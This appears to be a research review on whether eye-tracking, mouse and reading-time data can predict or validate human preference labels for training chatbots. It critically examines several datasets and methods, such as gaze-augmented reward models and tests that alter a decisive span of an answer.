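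Other experiments also point to a small effect. Zylberberg and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Bhatnagar and Orquin in which manipulating attention typically moved choices by about 2 to 4% from a starting point of 50%. The attentional model predicts a much larger effect. With its fitted values, someone who spends three quarters of the time looking at one of two snacks, both rated 5, will choose it about 85% of the time. When Shimojo and colleagues had people look at one face for three quarters of the time, they chose it at most about 60% of the time. The comparison is loose, because that experiment used faces and people couldn't stop once they had decided, but the gap is large.

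In a 2021 review, Milica Mormann and Edward Russo concluded that the evidence that attention raises an option's value is weaker than researchers commonly assume. More evidence has appeared since. *Attention biases preferential choice by enhancing an option's value* reports that controlling what people looked at affected their preferences more than it affected a comparable judgement about what they saw. In *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex*, gaze amplified brain signals that track how much evidence a person has accumulated for an option. Looking therefore probably has a small influence on choice that matters mainly when the options are close in value. Much of the extra time people spend looking at the chosen option is probably a result of the choice.

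### Choosing between AI-made images

Papadopoulos and colleagues extended this research to preference labels. Thirty people each compared 60 pairs of photorealistic AI-made images, for a total of 1,800 comparisons. The screen showed both images and the prompt that had produced them. People chose with the arrow keys, took as long as they liked (11 seconds on average) and then rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The researchers gave no criteria for what makes an image better. They excluded pairs with severe defects, so most differences were subtle.

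Gaze was evenly divided until about a second before the key press, then shifted toward the image the person would choose, until about 80% of gaze was on it. To measure how well gaze predicts a choice, the researchers trained simple classifiers and tested them on people whose data they had not used in training.

| Information used | What it predicts | Accuracy | Accuracy of guessing | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
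| Location of the last fixation | Which image | 76% | 50% | Not reported |
| All gaze features | Which image | 75.1% | 50% | 0.79 |
| Gaze features without the last fixation's location | Which image | 67.6% | 50% | 0.71 |
| Number of switches between images | High confidence or not | 66.1% | 55% | 0.70 |
| All gaze features | High confidence or not | 62.4% | 55% | 0.67 |
| Response time | High confidence or not | 58.1% | 55% | 0.66 |

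The location of the last fixation predicted the choice as well as all the features together. The first fixation did not predict the choice. Without the last fixation's location, accuracy dropped to 68%, and the researchers take this as a sign that gaze favours the chosen image throughout the trial, not only at the end. That is possible, but the result doesn't establish it, because the remaining features still include how long people looked at each image in the final second.

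On average, people looked at the chosen image for 2.30 seconds and at the other for 2.13, a difference of 0.17 seconds. The cascade could account for all of this difference. If the share of gaze on the chosen image rises steadily from 50% to 80% over the last second, it averages 65%, so someone who looks only at the two images during that second spends 0.30 seconds more on the chosen one. Someone who looks at them for a little over half of that second spends 0.17 seconds more. A better test would remove the last second or two from every feature and see how much of the 68% is left.

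A check on text labels would face the same problem. If a rater has already decided on answer A and rests their eyes on it for a second before pressing the key, the software will count about four fixations as reading.

### Switching and confidence

The cascade was similar whether or not people felt sure of their choice. By the key press, gaze on the chosen image had reached 78% in low-confidence trials and 82 to 84% in the others, which isn't a statistically reliable difference. But people switched between the images more often with low confidence (0.38 times a second) than with high confidence (0.31). In an 11-second trial, that is about four switches compared with three and a half.

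This result is useful because it comes from the same kind of task that produces preference labels and agrees with de Langis and colleagues' finding that raters who disagreed went back and forth between answers more often. But much of the information is available without an eye tracker, because people take longer when they are unsure. Response time alone reached an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.70 for the number of switches.

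Confidence is also a poor guide to whether a label rests on the content. In the version of the limescale pair where the bleach advice comes at the end of the long answer with numbered steps, a rater who likes numbered steps may choose that answer quickly and confidently, without a second look at the short one. A rater who recognizes the danger may choose the short answer just as quickly and confidently. A third rater, unsure whether bleach and vinegar are dangerous together, may switch between the answers several times because they are taking the decisive span seriously. A rule that trusted only confident labels would keep the first rater's label and discard the third's.

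### Can gaze reveal the grounds for a choice?

Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't analyse which parts of an image people looked at. Suppose one of two images contains a hand with six fingers. One person notices the hand and rejects the image, while another misses it and prefers the light in the other image. Both look last at the image they choose, and the classifier predicts both choices correctly. Its accuracy therefore doesn't depend on whether people had a good reason for their choice.

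Gaze can evidently predict a choice even when the grounds for it are not on the screen, which suggests that the two are not linked only because people inspect the evidence. The moral questions come close to this situation, since an answer like "never justifiable" contains no argument and people must draw their reasons from memory. In the first experiment by Pärnamets and colleagues, participants looked freely, without a secret target, and were asked to decide once they had looked at one answer for at least 750 milliseconds and the other for at least 250. They chose the answer they had looked at longer 59.6% of the time. Simion and Shimojo, in *Interrupting the cascade*, likewise argue that eye movements contribute to a decision even when there is nothing left to see.

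The gaze cascade that Shimojo and colleagues recorded was weaker when people judged roundness than when they judged attractiveness, so gaze may depend partly on what a person is judging. But the curves are averages over five people and compare different questions. A labelling project needs to find out which raters, all answering the same question, did so by reading the content.

Smaller areas of interest might also help. If a rater returns several times to a six-fingered hand and then prefers the other image, the hand is a plausible reason, which an analysis of whole images would miss. Timing still matters, because a rater who has already decided may look at the hand afterwards, just as people look at a snack they have already picked. Fixations on the hand several seconds before the key press are therefore better evidence that it influenced the choice than fixations in the last second.

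## Predicting preferences from reading behaviour

Several research groups have tried to use people's reading behaviour to predict which written answers they prefer, much as gaze predicted choices between AI-made images. This has commercial appeal because few chatbot users rate the answers they get. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, cite an estimate of 1 to 3%, whereas everyone who reads an answer moves their eyes over it, and usually the mouse as well.

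Predictions of preference from reading behaviour are better than guessing, though often only slightly. Researchers disagree even about whether people spend more time on the answer they prefer.

### Three sets of recordings

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues built the OASST-ETC dataset from OASST1, a public collection of assistant-style conversations that volunteers had ranked. For each of 360 prompts, they took the two answers furthest apart in the ranking. The 24 readers, who all had at least a master's degree, read the answers one at a time, rated each and then picked one. They could skip prompts they felt unqualified to judge. The researchers assigned each prompt to three people and averaged the reading measures of those who read it.

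He and colleagues built the GREAT dataset from 39 short texts in MT-Bench, a test set of chatbot answers that other people had already compared. Their 38 readers were non-native English speakers taking courses taught in English. Each reader judged 15 pairs of texts. For each pair, they read one text after the other, then saw both together and marked a preference on a five-point scale. After discarding faulty recordings, the researchers had 487 pairs of readings.

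Chang and colleagues designed their dataset, IFLLM, to be closer to everyday use. Crowdworkers chose a topic they wanted to know more about and asked at least three questions. In the comparisons, two chatbots answered side by side. Software recorded mouse position and estimated the worker's gaze from their webcam about ten times a second. The researchers removed 24 of the 83 workers, mainly because of poor recordings or half-hearted summaries of the conversation.

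| | OASST-ETC | GREAT | IFLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24 graduates in a laboratory | 38 students in a laboratory | 59 crowdworkers at home |
| Recording | Eye tracker | Eye tracker | Webcam and mouse |
| Material | 360 pairs of answers | 39 texts, shown in pairs | 695 comparisons from live conversations |
| Layout | One answer at a time | One text at a time | Two answers side by side |
| Whose preference the main analysis uses | OASST1 volunteers' | MT-Bench judges' | The users' own |

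The last row is important because, in the main analyses of the two laboratory datasets, the gaze data and the preference labels come from different groups of people.

### Results that point in opposite directions

In OASST-ETC, readers spent more time per word on the rejected answers. The difference was 0.20 standard deviations for total reading time, 0.18 for the first fixation on a word and 0.17 for the number of fixations. The difference in total reading time rose to 0.26 on the pairs that all three assigned readers had read. An obvious interpretation is that worse answers are harder to read.

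He and colleagues expected something similar. Their first hypothesis was that people would spend less time per pixel on better texts, because good writing reads smoothly, but texts with higher MT-Bench scores got more time per pixel. He and colleagues still count this as support for the hypothesis, because they think longer attention shows greater engagement. They also predicted that better texts would get less total fixation time, because good texts take less effort, and the result agreed with the prediction. They therefore interpret more time per pixel as a sign of engagement and more total time as a sign of effort, but if longer looking can mean either, almost any result would fit.

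Their remaining hypothesis about a single measure was that better texts would lead to more backward saccades, and they did. But looking back is as ambiguous as looking for longer, so this result doesn't show which interpretation of the time measures is right.

In IFLLM, people tended to prefer the answer they had spent more time on and read further into. De Langis and colleagues also found that people skipped less of the answers they chose.

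### Totals, length and whose label

Part of the disagreement probably comes from comparing total reading times with averages per word. Suppose someone reads the first 20 words of any answer at 0.4 seconds each and all later words at 0.3 seconds each. A 40-word answer takes 14 seconds, or 0.35 seconds per word. An 80-word answer takes 26 seconds, or 0.325 seconds per word. If the reader prefers the longer answer, the preferred answer gets more time in total but less per word, even though the reader reads both answers the same way.

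Something like this could reconcile OASST-ETC with IFLLM. Chang and colleagues found that users concentrated on the early part of an answer, especially when it was long, and the preferred answers in OASST-ETC were considerably longer than the rejected ones. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues put the difference in length at 3.37 standard deviations, which isn't directly comparable with the 0.20 for reading time. The length figure uses the variation among the averages of 24 readers, while the reading-time figure uses the variation among 326 pairs of answers. Each reader's average covers about 30 pairs, which removes most of the variation between pairs and so makes the length figure larger. For single pairs, the difference in length is closer to 0.6 standard deviations.

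If the differences are roughly normally distributed, the preferred answer was longer in about 73% of pairs, and the rejected answer got more reading time per word in about 58%. Picking the longer answer would therefore have predicted the labels better than reading time per word did.

Word length can't explain why the preferred answers were read faster, because they had slightly longer words, and longer words take longer to read.

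The source of the labels is just as important. The readers' own choices in OASST-ETC matched the original labels only 58% of the time, with a range of 42% to 70% across the eight groups of readers. Suppose that people look longer at each word of an answer they personally reject, and that nothing else affects their reading time. When the pairs are sorted by the original labels, this difference is reversed in the 42% of cases where the reader and the label disagree, so the average would be only 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16 of its full size. To produce the observed difference of 0.20 standard deviations, the difference for the readers' own choices would have to be about 1.25 standard deviations, and they would have to spend more time per word on the answer they rejected in nearly nine pairs out of ten. No dataset of people reading chatbot answers shows a link nearly that strong.

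The difference therefore probably comes mostly from the texts. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues ran the same answers through a model that predicts reading measures from text alone. It also predicted longer reading times for the rejected answers, by 0.12 standard deviations for total reading time and 0.22 for first fixations. The predicted number of fixations did not differ significantly, and neither did any of the measures on the smaller set of pairs that all three readers had read. Still, the model reproduced much of the pattern without any information about anyone's preferences.

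GREAT is harder to reconcile with the other two. Its better texts got more time per pixel but less time in total, the reverse of the pattern in the 80-word example. Both results would follow if the better texts were shorter. But He and colleagues also found that better texts had more backward saccades and a higher total for how unexpected their words were to a language model. Both measures tend to increase with length, so length can explain only some of these results. The labels don't explain the difference either, because the students' preferences matched the MT-Bench scores 80% of the time.

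The small number of texts may be the real reason. The regressions allow for differences between readers and between the chatbots that wrote the texts, but not between individual texts, so about 970 readings of 39 texts count as far more evidence than they are. The problem is clearest for the measure of unexpected words. Both this measure and the MT-Bench score depend only on the text, so every further reading of a text repeats the same two numbers. He and colleagues report a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ for this link, but a correlation of that size across 39 separate texts wouldn't be statistically significant. The gaze measures vary between readers, so they are less affected, but one or two unusual texts could still determine the sign of a coefficient.

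### How much gaze adds to a prediction

The three gaze measures in GREAT together explain about 10% of the variance in the MT-Bench scores. The measure of unexpected words explains 6% on its own, and all four measures together explain 12%. On held-out data, the regressions explain 8% with the gaze measures alone, 9% with the measure of unexpected words alone, and 12.5% with all four.

Some of this predictive power may come from text length. Dividing total fixation time by time per pixel gives a rough estimate of how long a text is. For example, if a reader spends 20 seconds on a text at 2 milliseconds per pixel, the text must cover 10,000 pixels. Together, the two measures explain 9.1% of the variance, more than the sum of the 1.3% and 6.4% they explain separately. One would expect this if combining them revealed something that neither shows alone, and length is a good candidate.

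He and colleagues also trained a small reward model to predict the students' own preferences, using the pairs where a student strongly preferred one text. The model picked the preferred text 60.1% of the time when given a language model's representation of the text and the measure of unexpected words. Adding the two time measures raised this to 63.9%, the best result of the four combinations they tried. Strong preferences make up about 30% of the data, or 146 pairs, so this improvement is five or six more correct predictions. When they trained on all pairs, including weak preferences and ties, the best overall accuracy rose only from 50.5% to 51.7%.

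The gains in IFLLM are larger. Models trained only on the question and the two answers predicted the user's choice about 55% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got the same text but no training on these choices, was right 53% of the time. Chang and colleagues suggest accuracy is this low because modern chatbots rarely make mistakes that are obvious to someone who doesn't know the topic.

They then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on features of how each person read. These included how long the gaze and the mouse rested on each answer and the furthest character each reached. The model correctly predicted 64.2% of choices.

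Most of the improvement came from the mouse data. Accuracy was 62.7% without gaze data and 60.9% without mouse data. Adding gaze data to the mouse data raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, or about 10 more correct predictions out of 695. The standard error of each accuracy is about one point, so the true contribution of gaze could be close to zero.

This weak result reflects the limits of webcams more than the limits of gaze, since webcam estimates are typically off by several lines. The mouse works well for long answers because people have to move it into the text box to scroll, so its position shows which answer they are reading and roughly how far they have got. On short answers, which need no scrolling, the mouse followed the gaze only loosely, and the random forest relied much more on gaze.

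The 64.2% accuracy is probably too high. Chang and colleagues first trained a random forest on all the comparisons to find the 50 most useful features, and only then split the data to test predictions made from those 50. A feature that fitted the test comparisons by chance could therefore be selected and raise the measured accuracy. With all the features, accuracy was 60.7%. The true figure may lie between the two, because removing useless features can also genuinely improve accuracy.

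Reading behaviour was less useful in tasks where users saw one answer at a time. It explained only about 5% of the variance in their ratings from 1 to 5, partly because many people gave nearly every answer the same rating. Predictions of whether users preferred the current answer to the previous one were better, at 62.9%, but they are based on 248 cases.

### Training a chatbot on predicted preferences

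Chang and colleagues then asked whether better predictions lead to better chatbots. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. DPO makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model as a reference to limit how far the trained model changes.

Each predictor labelled the comparisons, and every label came from a version of the predictor that hadn't been trained on that comparison. The researchers used the labels to train eight small language models with DPO, and had GPT-4.1 mini score the models' answers from 1 to 10 before and after training.

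| Source of the labels | Match with users' choices | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Gaze without mouse | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Mouse without gaze | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64.2% | 0.19 |
| The users' own choices | 100%, by definition | 0.11 |

The most accurate predictor, which used gaze data, didn't produce the best chatbots. Dropping gaze lowered the accuracy slightly but raised the gain from 0.19 to 0.35. That difference is about twice its standard error, so it needs confirmation, but the pattern across answer lengths makes sense. The gains were almost equal for short answers (0.22 without gaze and 0.20 with it) but further apart for long ones (0.43 and 0.23). Chang and colleagues suspect that the predictor had fitted noise in the gaze data.

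The bottom row is more surprising. All the predictors were meant to reproduce the users' own choices, yet training the chatbots on those choices improved them no more than training on predictions from the text alone. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the predictors also supplied a confidence for each label, and the training method gave more weight to confident labels. Even so, a predictor that matched every choice but supplied no confidence would give the same result as the bottom row.

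These results support using reading behaviour as a source of training data. The models trained on mouse-based labels gave answers about 11% shorter than before DPO, so they didn't raise their scores by writing more. People who checked facts online also preferred a model trained on mouse and gaze data to its earlier version, while text-based labels brought no such improvement. However, this test covered only 30 prompts and one small model. Perhaps people keep scrolling through an answer when they find it useful, and averaging over many users reduces the effect of careless individual choices.

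That would be useful to chatbot companies, but it doesn't show which of the original choices to trust. The predictors produced better training labels by replacing users' choices with different ones in more than a third of the comparisons, and no one checked whether those users had read less carefully than the others.

### Gaze predicted from the text

Recording real readers is slow and expensive, so some researchers use models to predict reading measures from the text, such as how long an average reader would spend on each word. These predictions are called synthetic gaze. The models are trained on recordings of people reading ordinary sentences.

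Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, built a system called GazeReward that adds such estimates to a reward model. It works in four steps:

1. A gaze-prediction model reads the prompt and an answer and estimates between one and five measures for each token, a word or part of a word. One version predicts only total reading time. Another adds measures such as the number of fixations and the share of readers who would look at the word.
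2. A small neural network converts these measures into the kind of numerical representation that the reward model uses for text.
3. The system either places the gaze representation in front of the text or adds the two together token by token.
4. The reward model trains on preference labels in the usual way, with the Bradley-Terry loss.

The researchers tried this with three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. On test pairs from OASST1, accuracy was 65.5% to 66.3% without gaze and 70.2% to 71.5% with the best gaze version of each model. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of answers that people had rated for helpfulness, accuracy rose from about 54% to between 58.7% and 62.4%. All 30 combinations of model, dataset and method were more accurate than the corresponding reward model without gaze.

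The gains look even larger on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, where one model improved from 41.2% to 60.5%, but that model started below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The OASST1 results also need a better baseline, such as always picking the longer answer. That rule would do about as well as the best of these models if the preferred answer is the longer one as often in the whole dataset as it seems to be in OASST-ETC.

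What these gains can mean is limited by where the gaze comes from. The predicted measures are a function of the text, $g(\text{text})$, and the reward model already has the text. In terms of probability:

$$P(\text{label} \mid \text{text},\, g(\text{text})) = P(\text{label} \mid \text{text})$$

The predicted gaze can't contain anything about the label that isn't already in the text. It can still help, because a reward model trained on about 6,000 pairs doesn't learn to use everything in the text. Predicted reading times may point it towards rare words or give it a ready-made measure of difficulty. The researchers acknowledge that GazeReward also has slightly more parameters than the reward models it is compared with. Replacing predicted gaze with word length and frequency would show whether the eye-tracking data contribute anything beyond these properties.

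Synthetic gaze is also the same for every rater, because it depends only on the answers. It can't show which raters read the sentence about bleach, even if it accurately predicts preferences between the limescale answers.

In *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025) also use predicted gaze, both in the reward model and to divide the reward for a whole answer among its tokens. They report that training reaches the same or slightly better performance in less time. This is useful, but the same limitation applies.

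### Real readers in the training data

In *The Pupil Becomes the Master*, Kiegeland, Reich and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking data from real readers as feedback in DPO to teach a language model to write text with a chosen sentiment, such as positive or negative. They conclude that gaze can be a valuable signal for this task. Their aim was to reduce the need for explicit preferences, which are expensive to collect, not to check whether existing ones are sound.

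Bondar, Reich and Jäger (2025), in *AlEYEgnment*, used recordings of 38 people reading 153 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair was grammatical and the other wasn't, and each person read only one of the two. Ordinary DPO tells the model which sentence is better but not by how much. Bondar and colleagues reasoned that gaze could fill this gap, because serious errors disrupt reading more than slight ones. They therefore added a second term to the training loss:

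$$\ell_{\text{gaze}} = \cos(h_1, h_0) \times \lVert g_1 - g_0 \rVert$$

Here $h_1$ and $h_0$ are the model's internal representations of the grammatical and the ungrammatical sentence, and the cosine measures how similar they are. The vectors $g_1$ and $g_0$ contain reading measures for the two sentences, so the second factor, the distance between these vectors, is large when people read the sentences very differently. If the cosine is 0.9, a distance of 2 adds 1.8 to the loss, and a distance of 0.5 adds 0.45. Training pushes the two representations apart more strongly in the first case.

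Bondar and colleagues report that the extra term made the model better at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They also tested whether adding synthetic gaze data for another 30 pairs would help further.

The distance reflects differences between readers as well as between sentences, a weakness that also matters for preference labels. No one read both versions of a sentence, so $g_1$ and $g_0$ always come from different people. A slow reader and a fast reader can produce a large distance even if the two sentences are equally easy to read. The researchers drew 20 random pairs of readers for each pair of sentences, which makes the result less dependent on any one reader but does not remove the effect of differences between readers.

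This research uses gaze recorded from people reading the text, and it has a good basis in reading research, since grammatical errors reliably slow readers down. But the correct answer came from the existing classification of the sentences, and gaze only showed how much the error mattered. Checking a preference label is the reverse problem, because the label is in doubt and no one has established the correct answer beforehand.

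### Why a predictable label can still be a bad one

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs of answers. The first always picks the longer answer. The second checks the facts and picks the more accurate answer, which is the longer one in 50 of the pairs. Both raters spend more time on the longer answer in 90 pairs because there is more to read. A program then predicts that each rater preferred whichever answer they looked at for longer.

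| | Predictions for the first rater | Predictions for the second rater |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the longer answer is more accurate | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Correct when the shorter answer is more accurate | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Correct overall | 90% | 50% |

The program is very good at predicting labels that depend on length, but no better than guessing at those that depend on accuracy. A developer who treated its success as a sign of label quality would conclude that the rater who judged by length was reliable and that the rater who judged by accuracy was choosing at random.

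IFLLM shows how easily this could happen with real data. One of its most informative features is the furthest character that a person reached in each answer. For someone who reads to the end, that number is the answer's length, and Chang and colleagues describe it as an "effective response length". Their random forest gave these features more weight than the actual lengths, so reading behaviour probably carries information that length doesn't. But the extra information may only be that someone stopped reading one of the answers, and stopping early could cause a poor choice as easily as it could result from a good one.

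Accounting for length and other features of the text would not solve the problem. If gaze still improved the prediction after that, it would have to carry information about the individual rater, but that information could be about personal taste. A rater who likes numbered steps may look at the numbers first and return to them before choosing, while a rater who likes a friendly tone may linger on the greeting. Gaze would help a program learn what each of them prefers and so improve its predictions, even if neither rater had read the sentence about bleach.

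## Testing whether the label depends on the parts that matter

A label depends on the decisive span when the rater would have chosen differently if that part of the text had been different. Predicting labels accurately from gaze can't establish this. To test for it, researchers have to identify the decisive span before they look at the gaze data. Otherwise, whichever passage the rater looked at longest will seem to explain the choice.

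### Marking the span in advance

Experts can read the answers and mark the decisive span. For the OneStop recordings, annotators marked the part of each news paragraph that contains the information needed to answer a question, on average 32 of 109 words. This is harder without a question, because experts then have to find every error that could matter, and they may miss some. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reworked an existing dataset in which people had explained the errors in texts. Only 25% of the explanations were usable as they stood, and 27% needed difficult changes that required experts. The explanations also often left out errors. The researchers had a language model suggest more and checked its suggestions themselves, but in some cases even they couldn't tell whether something was an error. If an error is left unmarked, a rater who rejects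 an answer because of it will seem, in a gaze check, to have ignored the decisive span.

Researchers can also plant an error so that they know where it is. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to swap names or places in an answer, log each swap as a record of the decisive span, and rate how hard a general reader would find it to spot. But planted errors don't always work as intended. For *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), annotators checked the flaws a language model had inserted into research papers and judged that 90.2% damaged the paper's soundness and 79.4% were minimal. An edit that changes more than it has to may also alter an answer's length or style, which would make a change in the labels hard to interpret.

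A third option is to define critical errors in the labelling instructions. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) lists errors that typically outweigh an answer's strengths, including fabricated citations, invented quotations and made-up statistics. Raters then know which errors should decide their choice, but someone still has to find them. If both answers contain a fabricated citation, raters should fail both under these instructions, and the errors don't settle which answer is better.

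### Faults that have no single place

All three methods assume that the fault is somewhere in the text. Some faults aren't:

- **Omissions.** Answer A warns readers to keep vinegar off marble and limestone. Without that sentence, the answer could ruin someone's marble tiles, but it would contain no words for a rater to look at.
- **Tone.** A condescending answer may be condescending throughout, and no single sentence settles the matter.
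- **Contradictions.** An answer may say to leave the vinegar on for fifteen minutes and later warn against leaving it for more than five. Each sentence looks fine alone. A rater with a good memory needs only one look at each, so the record may show no movement between them.
- **Errors that only an outside source reveals.** An invented book title looks like a real one, however long the rater looks at it.

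The last kind seems to be common. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked 50 samples from people's conversations with chatbots. Twelve responses made factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented titles by real authors. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, questioned the chatbot until it made something up. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people judged some errors in image descriptions, including wrong colours, as more severe when they could see the image. For errors like these, recording whether the rater opened a source may be more useful than recording their gaze on the answer.

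The same fact-check points to a broader limit. Most of the conversations were about recommendations, feelings, politics or morals rather than facts. Many of the resulting choices probably have no decisive span, so a gaze check could reveal little about them.

### How reading changes around the answer to a question

Gaze is more informative when readers know what they are looking for. In *Eye Movements in Information-Seeking Reading*, Shubi and Berzak (2023) used recordings of 269 readers from the OneStop project to compare people who saw a question before reading a paragraph with people who saw it only afterwards. They divided each paragraph into the marked span and the text before and after it.

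Readers who knew the question spent 60 milliseconds less than other readers on each word before the relevant span and 48 milliseconds less on each word after it. Both groups spent about the same time on the span itself. People who know the question therefore read the rest of the text faster, rather than reading the relevant part more slowly.

Readers who knew the question also made more regressions (backward eye movements) within the span and were more likely to return to it after passing it. Measures that count only the first visit to a word showed no such difference between the span and the surrounding text, so most of the effect comes from re-reading, and a check based only on first-pass reading would miss it.

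Readers who knew the question answered wrongly 965 times. In 556 of these cases, they chose the answer that reflects a misunderstanding of the span, even though they had spent more time per word inside the span than outside it. This difference was smaller when they chose an answer that draws on another part of the paragraph or has no basis in the text. Gaze therefore helps distinguish readers who found the span from those who didn't, but readers who misunderstood the span had gaze patterns much like those of readers who understood it.

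Among people who read without a question, as preference raters usually do, reading time did not differ noticeably between right and wrong answers, either inside or outside the span.

### Recovering the reader's goal

Software can tell from a single eye-tracking recording whether a person was looking for specific information or reading for general understanding. The best single model in *Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements* did this with 90.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and 59% for using reading speed alone. Each participant did only one kind of reading, so a model could score well by recognising individual readers. But the model was still right 88.2% of the time when both the reader and the text were new to it.

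The model was right 61% of the time using the first 1% of fixations, about half a second of reading, and 77.6% of the time using the first 5%, about 1.5 seconds. Most readers have covered only a few words by then and haven't reached the relevant passage, so the early predictions must rest largely on how they read, such as whether they skim. Such predictions could help to show whether raters are searching for something, but not what they are searching for.

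Hadar, Shubi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading*, tried to recover each reader's question from their eye movements. They used the 180 OneStop participants who had seen a question before reading. Each paragraph has three possible questions, two about the same span and one about a different span, so the researchers could test whether gaze reveals only the relevant place or also what the reader wanted to know about it.

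| Task | Best model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the right question out of three | 49.3% | 33.0% |
| Pick a question about the right span | 70.9% | 55.3% |
| Tell apart two questions about the same span | 57.3% | 49.9% |

The middle row needs careful reading because two of the three questions share a span. A program that always named one of those two would pick the right span two thirds of the time, not far below 70.9%. But the model must have done more than that. If it had always named one of those two and told them apart with 57.3% accuracy, it would have picked the right question only about 38% of the time, well below 49.3%.

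The right question was easier to identify when people spent longer reading inside the span and harder when they spent longer outside it. Yet two simple methods that used only the time spent on each word did no better, or barely better, than guessing. The successful model relied mainly on the order in which people looked at the words. Gaze checks based on dwell time may therefore be unreliable, because one person's reading times for one paragraph are very noisy.

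Hadar and colleagues also had language models reconstruct the reader's question from the text and the gaze record. These reconstructions were generally better than those of models with no gaze data, but much worse for new texts than for familiar ones. On new texts, a different human-written question about the same span was closer to the true wording than any of the reconstructions.

For preference labels, the most promising use would be to check whether raters follow a specific instruction. If raters are told to look for dangerous advice and the instruction works, those who recognise the danger should return to the bleach sentence more than to the sentences around it. A rater who doesn't know that bleach and vinegar react has no reason to return to it, even if they are following the instruction carefully.

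### Words people look at and words they call important

If gaze showed what a judgement rests on, people would presumably look longest at the words they consider important. *A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles* (de Langis and Kang, 2022) tested this for writing style. Twenty people read 90 short texts, averaging about 22 words, in blocks of ten. The researchers announced a style at the start of each block, such as polite messages, but two of the ten texts had the opposite style. They expected readers to linger on the words that made a text unexpectedly rude or friendly. For comparison, other participants read the same text in a block where its style was expected.

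The researchers then compared three ways of finding the important words: gaze, highlighting by three annotators from an earlier project, and a calculation of how strongly each word affected a language model's classification of the text. They split each set of scores at the median and measured overlap by dividing the number of text regions that both methods selected by the number that at least one selected. The overlap between gaze and each of the other methods was 0.26 to 0.31. The overlap among all three was 0.05 to 0.06, and most correlations between the scores were close to zero.

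De Langis and Kang describe this as a substantial difference with some agreement, but even the agreement is doubtful. If two unrelated methods each selected a random half of the regions, on average both would select a quarter of them and at least one would select three quarters, an overlap of 0.33. For three unrelated methods, the overlap would be one seventh, or 0.14. The actual overlaps are lower in both cases. The comparison is rough, because annotators' scores take only a few values and can't be split exactly in half, but the overlaps are no evidence that people look longest at the words that others highlight.

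One reason may be that important words are often easy to read. In "Thank you for your kind comment", annotators highlighted "thank you", while readers looked mainly at "your kind comment". A brief look at a familiar phrase can be enough to tell whether a message is polite. But names and film titles attracted attention even though they reveal little about style.

The experiment was small, and the readers and annotators were different people, so it doesn't compare anyone's gaze with their own account. Tone is also hard to study through gaze. A factual error like the advice about bleach has a more definite location in the text, and readers who notice it have more reason to stop there.

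### Are stated reasons a better guide?

A written reason can be better evidence than any pattern of fixations that a rater understood the content. A rater who writes "B tells you to mix bleach with vinegar, which is dangerous" has clearly read the sentence and understood the problem.

But people also give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. Wu describes an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, yet nobody mentioned its position. They said they had noticed differences between the stockings.

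Wu's own experiment, in which raters had to justify an answer they had actually rejected, gives a more mixed picture than the headline figure of 91% unnoticed swaps. Language models traced the content of each justification, and their classifications were then checked by hand:

| What the justification referred to | Cases out of 200 |
|---|---|
| The swap itself, because the rater noticed it | 18 |
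| The answer the rater had originally chosen | 69 |
| The rejected answer on the screen | 42 |
| Nothing specific, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 |

Of the 111 specific justifications from raters who didn't report the swap, 62% described the answer the rater had originally chosen, even though the other one was in front of them. These raters had apparently remembered something about their choice. The other 38% cited material that couldn't have been the reason for the choice.

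Some projects try to separate raters' choices from their reasons. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), raters compared two recordings of synthetic speech and had to submit an overall choice, which the software then locked, before they saw the detailed rating scales. This stops the detailed ratings from changing the choice, but raters can still adjust their ratings to fit it.

A specific, correct reason is therefore better evidence than gaze that the rater noticed the decisive span. A vague reason is weak evidence either way, since a careful rater may not bother to write more. Neither reasons nor gaze can show what the rater would have chosen if the span had been different.

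### Changing only the decisive span

Changing the span directly tests whether the label depends on it. One group of raters compares answer A with the original answer B, which recommends adding bleach to the vinegar. Another group sees the same pair, except that B now says to "add some more vinegar". Raters are assigned to the groups at random, so any reliable difference between the groups' choices comes from the changed words.

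Suppose that 90% choose A when B mentions bleach and 60% when it doesn't. Call these shares $p_1$ and $p_0$. If the bleach never makes anyone like B more, the share of correct labels that depended on it is:

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} = \frac{0.90 - 0.60}{0.90} \approx 33\%$$

The other two thirds of the raters would have chosen A anyway. Some of them may have noticed the bleach, but they also had another sufficient reason, such as the numbered steps. The test is more informative when the error is in the answer that raters would otherwise prefer. If 30% reject the long answer with the numbered steps when it is harmless, and 75% reject it when it recommends bleach, then 60% of the correct labels depended on the span.

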